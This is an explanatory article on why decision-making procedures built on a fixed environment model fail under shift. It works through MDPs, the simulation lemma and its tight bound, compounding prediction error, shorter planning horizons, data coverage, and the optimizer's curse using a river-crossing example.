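# Brittleness of Learned and Planned Decision-Making in Changing Environments

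## Decision-making on a fixed model, and what it means to be brittle

In automated decision-making, brittleness is a large loss of value that follows a modest change in the environment and that a better response would have avoided. The term applies to any procedure that chooses actions one after another, such as a game-playing program, a robot's walking controller, a system that dispatches ambulances, or a language model that operates a computer. Engineers usually prepare such a procedure for one fixed description of the world, either by training it in a simulator or by writing the description down and having a computer work out the best plan. The procedure then has to act in a world that may never have matched the description, or may have stopped matching it.

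In the 1980s, researchers used the word "brittle" to describe expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually did not detect when a problem was beyond them. For example, MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for cholera, and the patient would most likely die long before the course ended. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, used the word for failure on problems that a program's builders had not foreseen, and hoped to prevent it with a very large store of everyday knowledge.

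### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task by a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action.

A traveller who has to cross a river can choose between two actions at the start. Taking a short bridge gives a reward of 1 if the traveller gets across and 0 if not. Taking a long road to a safer crossing always gives a reward of 0.8.

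A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value from a state s is the sum of rewards it can expect to collect from there, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 22 steps counts for about 0.80 now, which is one way to see why the long road has a lower return than a successful crossing. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets the discount factor as if the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step.

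The best achievable value, V⋆, satisfies Bellman's equation, which splits a long problem into one step and a remainder:

V⋆(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ]

The sum is over the possible next states. If the bridge holds with probability 0.95, the equation reduces to comparing 0.95 with 0.8, and the optimal policy takes the bridge. Because the equation depends on P and R, the policy is guaranteed to be optimal only for that particular P and R.

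An agent, the program that chooses actions, seldom has the true P and R. At most it has a model, P̂ and R̂, which describes how the environment responds to actions. People supply this model, or the agent learns it from data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, treats the model as the agent's understanding of its environment, and as optional. Model error is the difference between the model's predictions and the environment's actual behaviour. The agent also often sees only an observation of the state, such as a camera image that could fit several places, instead of the full state.

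### Trial and error, supplied models, learned models

Learning by trial and error needs no model at all. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a number Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves that number a little way, by a step size η, towards what the agent has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

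After many trips, the traveller's number for the bridge settles near 0.95 and the number for the road at 0.8, so the policy is to take the bridge. The traveller keeps only these two numbers, with no record of the bridge's planks or ropes.

A planner uses a model to compute the consequences of actions at decision time. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as something that lets an agent return to the same state and try another action, as people do in their heads. An agent without a model has to continue from the state its last action led to. The rules of a board game are a model, so the designers can supply it. AlphaZero, which mastered chess and shogi by playing against itself, plans with the supplied rules. It also learns a policy and a value function to guide the planning, so it belongs to both the planning and learning traditions.

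When nobody can write the rules down, the agent can estimate them and plan with the estimate. The simplest estimate, P̂(s′ | s, a), is the number of times action a in state s led to s′, divided by the number of times the agent tried a in s. If 19 of 20 trial crossings succeed, the learned model gives the bridge a 0.95 chance of a successful crossing. But with only 20 trials, a bridge whose true chance is 0.8 would produce a record at least that good about 7% of the time, so a learned model can be wrong even before the world changes.

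All of these methods send the traveller over the bridge, but they respond differently when the bridge gets worse. A trial-and-error learner needs enough failed crossings to lower its estimate of the bridge's value. A planner changes course at its next decision if someone corrects its model. Until then, it keeps accurately calculating what would happen if the bridge had not changed.

### What can change, and whether the agent knows

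A shift is a difference between the environment used to train or compute a procedure and the one in which it acts. A shift can enter at several points.

| What changes | Example on the river |
|---|---|
| Transitions | Rot lowers the bridge's chance of holding |
| Rewards | A toll cuts what the road pays |
| Observations | Fog hides the sign that marks the bridge |
| Available actions | A landslide closes the road |
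| Other agents | Other travellers crowd onto the bridge |

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of agents that keep learning throughout their lives, defines its most general problem as one in which every component of the task is a function of time. Other agents don't need a separate component. If the other travellers have fixed habits, their average behaviour can be included in the transition function P and the reward function R, as the weather is. Once they begin to learn, P and R change even if the river, bridge and road stay the same. The review also distinguishes changes that the agent causes from those it does not. A bridge rots in the rain whatever the agent does, but it may also wear out because the agent walks on it.

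Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point to cases in which an action keeps its name but its effect changes, as when someone rewires a control so that "left" now means right. This is less visible than an action disappearing, and everything the agent recorded about "left" before the change is now evidence about the wrong action.

Some shifts leave the right action in familiar situations unchanged. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that earns or loses reward by touching objects. If a new kind of object appears that the robot should leave alone, the drift is "virtual", because the right action towards the old objects stays the same. If an object that used to bring a reward now brings a punishment, the drift is "real". Virtual drift can still do damage, because a policy that has only met rewarding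 objects may well reach for the new one.

When an environment changes matters as much as what changes. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit of simulated tasks whose rules vary over time. The rules may change once or several times within an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), or only between episodes. For gradual change, theorists usually assume that over any interval, a component changes by less than a constant C times the interval's length. For abrupt change, they assume periods without change, separated by jumps. Some such assumption is necessary, as the 2020 review argues, because an environment that changes arbitrarily gives no consistent signal to learn from. Old conditions can also return, making experience that had become misleading useful again.

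Whether something counts as a change depends partly on what the state includes. For example, a taxi driver meets different traffic at eight in the morning and at noon. A fixed MDP can model this difference if its state includes the time of day, but otherwise rush hour counts as a shift.

Keplinger and colleagues distinguish between an agent learning that something has changed and learning the new value. In their toolkit, the agent may get no notice, a notice only that something has changed, a notice that includes the size of the change, or an up-to-date model. With an up-to-date model, our traveller can recompute. With only a notice of change, the traveller has reason to doubt the bridge but does not know how far to lower their estimate of it. Even an up-to-date model may not help an agent that relies on a trained policy, since it may have no time to train another. Run and Ding point out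 that if a change is clearly announced, success in a test mostly shows that the agent can use announcements.

### Brittleness and mere difficulty

Suppose the bridge has a 0.95 chance of success in the model, so the plan is to take it. Rot then lowers the true chance to 0.6, but nobody updates the model. The traveller still takes the bridge and now earns 0.6 on average, a performance drop of 0.35. The best option after the rot is the road, which earns 0.8, so 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15 of the drop was unavoidable. Taking the road would have avoided the other 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.20. This avoidable part is the regret, the shortfall against the best policy for the current environment, and it is the part that matters for brittleness.

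Now suppose a flood damages both routes, so that the bridge holds with probability 0.6 and the road is worth only 0.5. The traveller's score falls by the same 0.35, because the flood has lowered the best score any plan could achieve. The bridge is still the better choice, so the regret is zero and the plan is not brittle.

The score can also stay the same when a better choice becomes available. If a new surface raises the road's reward to 1 while the bridge's stays at 0.95, a traveller who keeps taking the bridge scores the same as before but forgoes 0.05 on every trip. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives related warnings about the gap between training and test scores. The test environments may happen to be easier or harder than the training ones, and a policy that acts at random is likely to show no gap.

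The best choice on the river changes when the bridge's chance of success equals the road's reward, at 0.8. A plan to take the bridge that assumes a chance of 0.95 remains best until the chance falls by 0.15, while one that assumes 0.81 is already wrong at 0.79. Near 0.8, a tiny change can therefore reverse the decision, but a traveller who stays with the bridge at 0.79 loses only 0.01 in expected reward. Brittleness requires a large loss, so a change in the best action is not enough by itself.

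A modest shift causes a large loss only if something magnifies it, as a sequence of steps does. If the bridge has ten planks and each holds with probability 0.995, the whole bridge holds with probability 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.95. If each plank's probability falls to 0.95, the bridge's falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The drop is under five percentage points for each plank but thirty-five for the bridge. Whether the change counts as modest depends on which of these is measured, so anyone who calls a procedure brittle has to state the units in which the change was small.

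### Robustness and adaptation

Robustness means retaining value under a shift without any further learning. Adaptation means recovering value afterwards by learning, replanning or revising a strategy. A traveller who always takes the road is perfectly robust to rot in the bridge, but gives up 0.15 in value on every trip while the bridge is sound. *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026) reports a similar case in a study of robots that share and reuse learned behaviour. A change could worsen one system's performance less than another's, yet the first system could still take longer over its tasks in the changed environment.

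*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures robustness and adaptation separately in agents moved through a series of altered environments. Robustness was measured by comparing an agent's average return in the first 20 episodes after a switch with its return in the last 20 before it, and adaptation by its return in the last 20 episodes in each environment. Agents under a light penalty for complex policies ended up with higher scores in each environment but fell further at the next switch. Under a heavy penalty, the score just after a switch could even exceed the score just before it, partly because these agents learned slowly and were still improving when the switch came, so the increase is not evidence of robustness alone.

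Engineers who want robustness can train one policy across a range of environments. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) instead optimises a policy for a single reference environment, works out how the best policy shifts as another agent's behaviour changes, and adjusts accordingly. The distinction between robustness and adaptation is less clear when a policy has memory. Kirk and colleagues rule out further training in the test environment but allow a policy to adjust within an episode to what it has observed so far. Such a policy can adapt even though it is frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed.

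"Brittle" and "robust" are also used in related senses. Kirk and colleagues call learning algorithms brittle because their results vary greatly with tuning, and *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies "learning robustness", the ability to learn a task at all from noisy data. Both uses concern how a policy is learned, not its avoidable loss after a shift.

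An agent that adapts can still lose reward, both while detecting a change and after responding to it. Suppose nobody tells the traveller about the rot. At a true chance of 0.6, five crossings bring two failures on average. If the chance were still 0.95, two or more failures in five would occur only about 2% of the time, so five trips may be enough to raise serious doubt about the old figure. Those trips also add 5 × 0.20 = 1.00 in regret, equal to the value of one successful crossing. Once the traveller switches to the road, they get no further evidence about the bridge. If carpenters repair it, the traveller goes on collecting 0.8 where 0.95 is available and cannot tell from the score that anything is wrong.

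## What the mathematics says about acting on a wrong model

On the ten-plank bridge, a small loss of reliability in each plank made the whole crossing much less reliable. The simulation lemma is a general theorem of this kind in reinforcement learning. It bounds the difference between a policy's value in a model and its value in the world, based on the model's error at a single step and how far ahead the agent looks. The lemma applies to any two MDPs with the same states and actions, so it also bounds how much a frozen policy's performance can drop when its environment shifts.

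### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the lemma while studying how much experience an agent needs before it can act almost optimally. Later authors restated it, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form, for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

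The left side is the gap between the true value of policy π from state s and its value in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of any single step. ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured by summing the absolute differences over all possible next states. If a plank always holds but the model gives it a 0.99 chance of holding, the probabilities of holding and breaking are each off by 0.01, so ε_T is 0.02. Half of ε_T, here 1%, is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes.

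The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 it equals 100, which is also the highest value any policy can have, since the reward at each step is at most 1. Reward errors affect a policy's value in proportion to the horizon, so an error of 0.01 at every step changes the value by at most 1.

Transition errors enter with the horizon squared, and the usual proof shows why. It splits the error, much as Bellman's equation splits value, into the present step and the remainder:

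error now ≤ ε_R + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γ × (largest error one step later)

The middle term is the reward that one mistake about the next state can lose. The model misplaces a share ε_T/2 of the probability, and landing in the wrong state can lose at most all future reward, which is worth 1/(1 − γ). The last term accounts for the same mistake at every later step, and adding up these losses gives a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr also give a version for tasks of H steps without discounting, where the transition term is ε_T H(H − 1)/4. With 1% of the probability misplaced, this term is 12.25 for 50 steps and 49.5 for 100, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the possible error.

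Jamieson, in slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, writes the lemma as an exact equation for the case where only the transitions are wrong:

Q^π − Q̂^π = γ (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V^π

Here Q^π is the value of taking a given action first and following π afterwards. The factor (P − P̂)V^π is the one-step error, weighted by the values of the states the model confuses. The inverse matrix adds up these errors along the paths the policy follows in the model. A wrong model does no harm if it only confuses two states of equal value, because the weighted error is then zero, however badly the model predicts which of them comes next.

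The lemma is easier to extend to some settings than to others. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends it to policies that depend on everything the agent has seen so far, as is needed for agents with memory. Dropping the discount factor is harder. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) deals with tasks that end only when the agent reaches a goal, with a cost for every step. A policy that always reaches the goal in the model might never reach it in the world, and its cost would then be infinite. The guarantee therefore holds only under an extra condition on both the model's accuracy and the policy's cost in the model.

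### A tight version of the bound

With γ = 0.99, exact rewards and ε_T = 0.02, the lemma allows an error of 0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01²) = 99, when the largest possible value is 100. The lemma therefore seems to guarantee almost nothing for a model that is 99% right at every step.

Lobel and Parr traced much of this pessimism to the proof. At every step, the recursion counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced, as though all of the earlier probability were still in the right place. The total reaches 100% after 100 steps and an impossible 200% after 200 steps.

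Their proof follows the overlap instead. Imagine running the same policy in the world and in the model, and comparing the two distributions over states after t steps. For each state, take the smaller of its two probabilities, and add these up. The sum is 1 when the distributions agree completely and 0 when they have no state in common. One step of the model preserves at least a share 1 − ε_T/2 of whatever overlap remains, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. With 1% misplaced per step, about half is left after 69 steps and 37% after 100. Only the part outside the overlap can produce a transition error, and it can never exceed the whole. Summing over all steps gives

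|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which for the same numbers is 100 − 1/0.0199, or about 49.75.

| Probability misplaced per step | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.75 |
| 2% | 198 | 66.4 |

(Both bounds are for γ = 0.99, exact rewards and a maximum value of 100.)

For small errors, the two bounds are nearly equal, and Lobel and Parr show that the original is the best straight-line approximation to theirs. For larger errors, the original bound soon exceeds the maximum possible value and becomes uninformative.

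This bound cannot be improved under the same assumptions, because an example with two states attains it. In the true environment, the first state gives a reward of 1 at every step and always leads back to itself, so its value is 100. The second state gives no reward and also leads back to itself. The model is the same except that it has a 1% chance at each step of moving from the first state to the second. The first state's value in the model is therefore 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. This is about 49.75 below the true value, which equals the bound. The chance of leaving the first state acts like extra discounting and cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. If the model and the true environment are swapped, the model overestimates the value by the same amount.

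### From a wrong forecast to a wrong choice

The bound so far applies to forecast error, which is the difference between a single policy's values in two environments. Brittleness depends on regret, and a large forecast error can cause no regret, as when the flood damaged both routes.

The regret from following the policy that is best in the model, instead of the truly best policy, is at most twice the evaluation bound. The model's estimate may be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the chosen one, each by at most the evaluation bound. Since the chosen policy scores at least as well in the model, its true value can fall short of the best policy's by no more than the sum of these two errors. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) prove the same factor of two in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

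In the river example, suppose each value in the model may be off by up to 0.1. The road is worth 0.8 but is listed as 0.7 in the model, and the bridge is worth 0.61 but is listed as 0.71. The traveller takes the bridge because its modelled value is higher, and loses 0.19, nearly twice the error in either value.

Long tasks allow much larger losses. Suppose an agent chooses once between two jobs at γ = 0.99. The first pays 1 per step forever, so it is worth 100, but the model wrongly includes a 1% chance of ending at each step, which lowers the estimate to 50.25. The second pays 0.51 per step and has a real 1% chance of ending at each step, so it is worth about 25.6, but the model omits that chance and the estimate rises to 51. The agent takes the second job and loses about 74, although the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at any step. The doubled bound for this case is 99.5.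 Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight for evaluating a policy, but they do not claim that the doubled version is tight.

Doubling covers the worst case, in which the model undervalues one policy and overvalues the other. A planner may tend to cause this case by picking the actions its model overrates, but that is a separate question about optimisation.

### How prediction errors compound

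The simulation lemma treats a predicted next state as either right or wrong, however close it is to the true one. This is reasonable for a bridge that either holds or breaks, but not for a robot arm. A model that always places the arm a millimetre from its true position has the largest possible error by this measure, yet it may be perfectly adequate for planning.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measure a model's error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. They give the example of an environment that randomly adds or subtracts a fixed number and a model that does the same with a slightly different number. The two can disagree completely if predictions are counted only as right or wrong, but the Wasserstein distance between them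 is just the difference between the two numbers.

Whether such errors stay small depends on the Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. Suppose the model is off by at most Δ in one step. At the next step, the environment or the model stretches the existing error by at most K, and the model adds a new error of at most Δ. Hence

error after n steps ≤ Δ (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

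K can be the smaller of the environment's constant and the model's. With the same one-step error of 0.01, the bound after 50 steps is about 0.1 if each step multiplies errors by 0.9, 0.5 if errors neither shrink nor grow, and about 11.6 if each step multiplies them by 1.1. Asadi and colleagues show that the error reaches the bound in a simple system where the environment multiplies its state by K at each step and the model does the same, then adds Δ.

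They also limited K on purpose by capping the size of the weights in neural-network models of two standard balancing tasks. They trained the models on 15,000 recorded transitions for Cart Pole and 10,000 for Pendulum, then trained policies inside the models and tested them on the actual tasks. An intermediate cap gave the best policies. A very low cap presumably stops the network from representing the real motion, while a high one lets errors grow.

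The compounding bound assumes a fixed sequence of actions. If a policy responds to the state, a wrong predicted state also leads to a different action, which can add to the error. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) covers this case for deterministic environments, using a constant L_π for how sharply the policy's action changes with the state and L_f for how sharply the next state changes with its inputs. The value error stays bounded if γ L_f (1 + L_π) is below 1. At γ = 0.99 and L_f = 0.9, L_π must be below about 0.12, so the policy's action can barely change with the state. The condition is this strict partly because it assumes that every reaction widens the gap between the predicted and true states, even though a controller that steers back towards its path reacts strongly and narrows that gap.

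### Planning less far ahead

Since the horizon magnifies model error, an agent with a poor model might do better to look less far ahead, even when it will be scored on the distant future. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound that makes this trade-off explicit. They separate the evaluation discount γ_eval, which belongs to the task, from the planning discount γ, which the designer may set lower. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

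loss ≤ (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2 / (1 − γ)²) √( log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second comes from estimating the transitions with only n observations of each action in each state, and it grows with γ.

|Π| counts the policies that could be optimal at planning discount γ if the transitions were unknown. At γ = 0 there is normally only one, because the agent just takes the largest immediate reward and the transitions are irrelevant. As γ rises, more policies become candidates. For 10 states and 2 actions, the count eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Choosing among many candidates with little data invites overfitting, in which the winner owes its place to accidents in the sample, and a short horizon reduces the number of candidates.

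Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, at an evaluation discount of 0.99. For each MDP they generated data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short trajectories of random actions, 1,000 sets of each size. They estimated a model from each set by counting, computed the best policy for that model at planning discounts from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated the policies in the true MDP. As the planning discount increased, loss first fell and then rose. The best planning discount increased with the amount of data, with averages between roughly 0.4 and 0.65. Those discounts correspond to horizons of about two to three steps, compared with 100 steps for the evaluation discount.

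A designer cannot measure the loss when the true environment is unknown. Jiang and colleagues therefore also chose the discount by cross-validation, estimating a model from one part of the data and scoring the resulting policy in a model estimated from the rest. This method performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every sample size.

The horizons are very short partly because each action in these random MDPs can lead to any of five of the ten states, so after a few steps the agent could be almost anywhere, whatever it did first. A two-step horizon would do very badly in a task where one early mistake closes off all later options.

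*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) puts that dependence on structure into the bound. The bound uses the largest difference in optimal value between any two states, and action variation, which is the most that a choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. If actions do not affect the next state, the agent loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. The paper also uses the Blackwell discount factor, the point above which a longer horizon no longer changes the optimal policy, so planning beyond it brings no benefit and still exposes the agent to model error.

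In 10,000 random MDPs, Lefebvre and Durand merged the 10 states into fewer and fewer observations, and the Blackwell discount tended to fall as the agent observed less. They then trained 150 policies on Cart Pole with different discounts and amounts of sensor noise. The longest horizon worked best with clean sensors, a shorter one could do better with moderate noise, and every horizon failed with heavy noise. These policies came from a trial-and-error learner without a model, so the experiment extends the idea of a shorter horizon beyond planning but doesn't test the bound.

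### Where the model has no data

The simulation lemma requires the error to be small in every state, for every policy. Few learned models meet that condition. Suppose a model is perfect in situations that make up 99% of its training data and completely wrong in the other 1%. Its average error over the data is 1%, but its error is 100% under a policy that spends all its time in those rare situations. If the traveller's records contain only trips by road, they do not constrain what the model predicts about the bridge.

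A more careful version of the bound weights the model's error in each state by how often the policy visits that state, so errors in states the policy never visits don't affect the bound. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) adapts such a result from earlier work. But to keep regret low, the model has to be accurate both in the states a good policy would visit and in the states that the policy computed from the model will visit, and nobody knows the second set until the model exists.

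*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) measures the mismatch between a model's training data and the situations a policy meets with a coverage constant, κ. To find κ, divide the policy's discounted visits to each situation by that situation's share of the data, and take the largest ratio. The paper's bound on value error is proportional to κ. If a policy can reach a situation that is missing from the data, κ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, no matter how well the model fits its data.

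Data that once had good coverage can lose it after a shift. For example, records from before a landslide may describe the old path in detail but contain nothing about the detour the traveller now has to take.

### Accurate predictions and useful ones

Even in familiar states, one-step accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a model helps a planner. Talvitie's example is Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship at the bottom of the screen fires bullets at three targets. Firing a bullet loses 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in line with the target's bullseye earns 10 more. The bullseyes move back and forth. The model predicts every pixel from the current image alone, so it can predict everything perfectly except which way a bullseye will move from the middle.

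This flaw matters even though an agent can score well without hitting a bullseye, because a planner feeds each predicted image back into the model to get the next one. The first wrong bullseye creates an image that the game would never produce, so it is unlike anything in the training data. The next prediction is worse, and after a few steps the targets themselves tend to vanish. Although the model has the lowest one-step error possible for its type, it is essentially useless for planning. Another model of the same type makes the same one-step errors on real images but recovers when it receives one of its own faulty images, and planning with it works.

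Talvitie trained models to recover from their own errors by running the model alongside the game and teaching it to predict the game's true next image from its own faulty one. This produced a good policy when the game's bullseyes moved, where standard training failed. Standard training did better when the bullseyes were fixed, which the model could in principle predict perfectly. The supporting proof requires a deterministic environment and simulated actions that do not depend on the state. In a random environment, the method can penalise a perfect model. For example, if the game and the model each flip a coin and get different results, the training counts an error even though the model is correct.

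Errors in a model's predicted images also cause problems for rewards. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) considers a model that garbles the image at the moment a bullet hits. A planner needs a reward for the garbled image, but even a reward function that is correct for every real image doesn't define one, because the garbled image can never occur in the real environment. The best reward for planning would be the one for the hit that the garbled image replaced.

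Asadi and colleagues found a similar failure in a grid world where the agent has to avoid two ghosts that move at random. One of the models they compared predicted the average next position. The ghosts' random moves average out to no movement, so the model predicted that they would stay still, which is no use to an agent trying to avoid them.

A model can also use its capacity to predict things that do not matter. Dann and colleagues imagine a room with a television showing static. A model that leaves out the static predicts the room badly, but it still gives every policy its correct value if the static affects neither rewards nor anything that leads to them. A model with limited capacity that is trained to predict the static may get the rest of the room wrong.

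One remedy for a wrong model is to train it against an opponent. The opponent searches for the policy whose value in the model differs most from its value in the real environment, and the model learns to reduce that gap. Searching all policies directly takes too much computation, so the method treats the search as an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem whose reward is the model's one-step error. A policy trained on that reward goes where the model's predictions are worst and collects data there.

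In tests on five control tasks, this reduced prediction error by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 in sensitive regions, such as moments of ground contact. On Pendulum, the average error, which is the usual measure, rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. Part of the gain came from better data, since the comparison model learned only from an initial data set designed to under-represent the sensitive regions.

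A second experiment measured how useful the models were for training policies. After a million steps of data collection, Dann and colleagues trained fresh policies entirely inside each learned simulator and tested them in the original environment, with five runs per task. Policies trained in their simulator came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in a conventionally trained simulator failed on three. The conventional method had gathered its data by seeking reward, so this comparison also mixes the effect of the training objective with that of the data. The original environments were themselves physics simulations, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a physical machine.

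### Worst cases and typical ones

A worst-case bound is most useful when it is small. Suppose a designer wants to be sure that planning in the wrong model loses no more than a tenth of the maximum value. At γ = 0.99, the doubled tight bound guarantees this if the model misplaces no more than about 0.05% of the probability at any step, or one transition in 1,900. At γ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.6%. The designer could use these limits to decide how much data to gather or how far ahead to plan, provided the model's error stays within them in every state the relevant policies can reach.

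A large bound means only that some environment with errors of that size would produce a large loss. The bound has no term for whether the agent can recover. In the two-state example that attains it, the agent never earns anything after the slip. If the second state instead led back to the first with a 10% chance at each step, in both the world and the model, the value error would fall from 49.75 to about 8.3, even though the model would still misplace 1% of the probability.

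The choice of error measure can similarly mislead. Asadi and colleagues generated 100,000 small random environments, each with a random model, and checked which measure of model error best tracked the error in value. The Wasserstein distance tracked it well when neighbouring states had similar rewards. When rewards were random, so that being near the right state did not help, the Wasserstein distance had no advantage over the other measures.

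The experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that a bound can be much larger than the typical loss. At an evaluation discount of 0.99, the first term of their bound alone is at least 90, out of a possible 100, for any planning discount up to 0.9. The losses they plotted for a characteristic MDP, averaged over its states, were at most about 5. The bound was therefore more than ten times the measured loss, but it correctly predicted that the best planning horizon would lengthen as the amount of data grew.

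## Why optimisation makes model errors costlier

A planner chooses the option with the highest estimated value under its model. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the model overestimates its value. Overfitting over a long planning horizon is one case of choosing an overestimated option, but this can happen whenever an agent chooses by estimated value.

### The optimizer's curse

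*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value. The chosen project tends to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero.

The argument needs only two premises: the estimates are unbiased, and the agent takes the option with the highest one. The winning estimate can't be lower than the estimate for the truly best option, since it is the highest of all. The estimate for the truly best option is right on average. So the winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best true value, and the chosen option cannot be worth more than that:

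E[estimate of chosen option] ≥ value of best option ≥ E[value of chosen option]

The expected disappointment is the difference between the two ends. It is zero if errors never change the choice, so an error that all the options share does no harm.

If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option looks worth 0.85 on average. With ten options it looks worth about 1.54, and with a hundred about 2.51. This effect, the optimizer's curse, weakens when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values lie 1 apart, the chosen option's expected shortfall from its estimate is 0.54, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. With values 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The shortfalls come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced the 0.22 and 0.05 they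 had printed because of a faulty simulation.

An agent can be disappointed by an option without having lost anything by choosing it. If ten options are all worth 0, the agent does equally well with any of them, whatever it expected. But suppose there is also a safe option that the agent knows is worth 1. A single uncertain option worth 0 will look better than the safe one 16% of the time. With ten uncertain options, at least one looks better 82% of the time, and with a hundred this is almost certain. The agent then chooses an option worth 0 over one worth 1, and this mistake becomes more likely the more options it considers.

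Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. Suppose the agent expects the values of doubtful options to centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and knows that its errors have a standard deviation of 1. It should then keep only 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or a fifth, of each estimate. A doubtful option now needs an estimate above 5 to beat the safe one, which almost never happens by chance. But the correction depends on knowing how large the errors are, and a shift can enlarge them without the agent noticing.

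### How a policy exploits its simulator

A planner picks an action in every state, so it chooses among a great many policies. Suppose a plan consists of 20 decisions, each with ten actions that all earn 0, and the model's reward for each action has an independent standard normal error. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54, so the plan that the model ranks best has a predicted reward of about 20 × 1.54, or 31, when its true reward is 0.

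Training in a simulator has the same effect, although the algorithm never lists the options. The algorithm changes the policy in whatever direction raises the simulated reward, whether the reward comes from accurate physics or from a flaw. Suppose a simulator lets a robot's foot sink slightly into the floor and then pushes it out with too much force. An ordinary walk rarely triggers this flaw. But when an accidental stamp produces a burst of speed during training, the algorithm makes stamping more likely, until the robot stamps at every step. On a real floor the robot gets no such push, and it may never have learned to walk normally.

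More simulated runs would average out random noise, but this kind of error is present in every run, so longer training makes the policy depend on it more. The opposite error, where the simulator makes a good movement look bad, is harder to find because the policy avoids the movement and collects no evidence that the simulator was wrong.

The simulator would pass a check against ordinary walking, because the flaw matters only when a policy exploits it. Engineers can vary the simulator's settings during training so that a trick has to work under all of them, but this doesn't remove a flaw that every setting shares.

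### The hedges that certainty removes

An agent that overrates nothing can still do badly if it plans as if it knew which environment it was in. Hedges are actions that limit the loss when the agent doesn't know its environment. They often have no use in a single known environment, so an optimal policy for that environment leaves them out.

Suppose a flood has destroyed one of two bridges, and a traveller thinks each is equally likely to be the broken one. The reward is 1 for crossing the intact bridge, −2 for trying the broken one and 0 for staying at home. In either world, the optimal policy is to cross the intact bridge. But the traveller's expected reward from trying either bridge is (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5, so the best policy for a single trip is to stay at home, which is optimal in neither world. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, use a problem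 with these payoffs to prove that no method of combining the optimal policies for each possible environment reliably produces the best policy under uncertainty. If the traveller can remember what happened and has many trips to make, the best policy is instead to try one bridge and then keep to the intact one.

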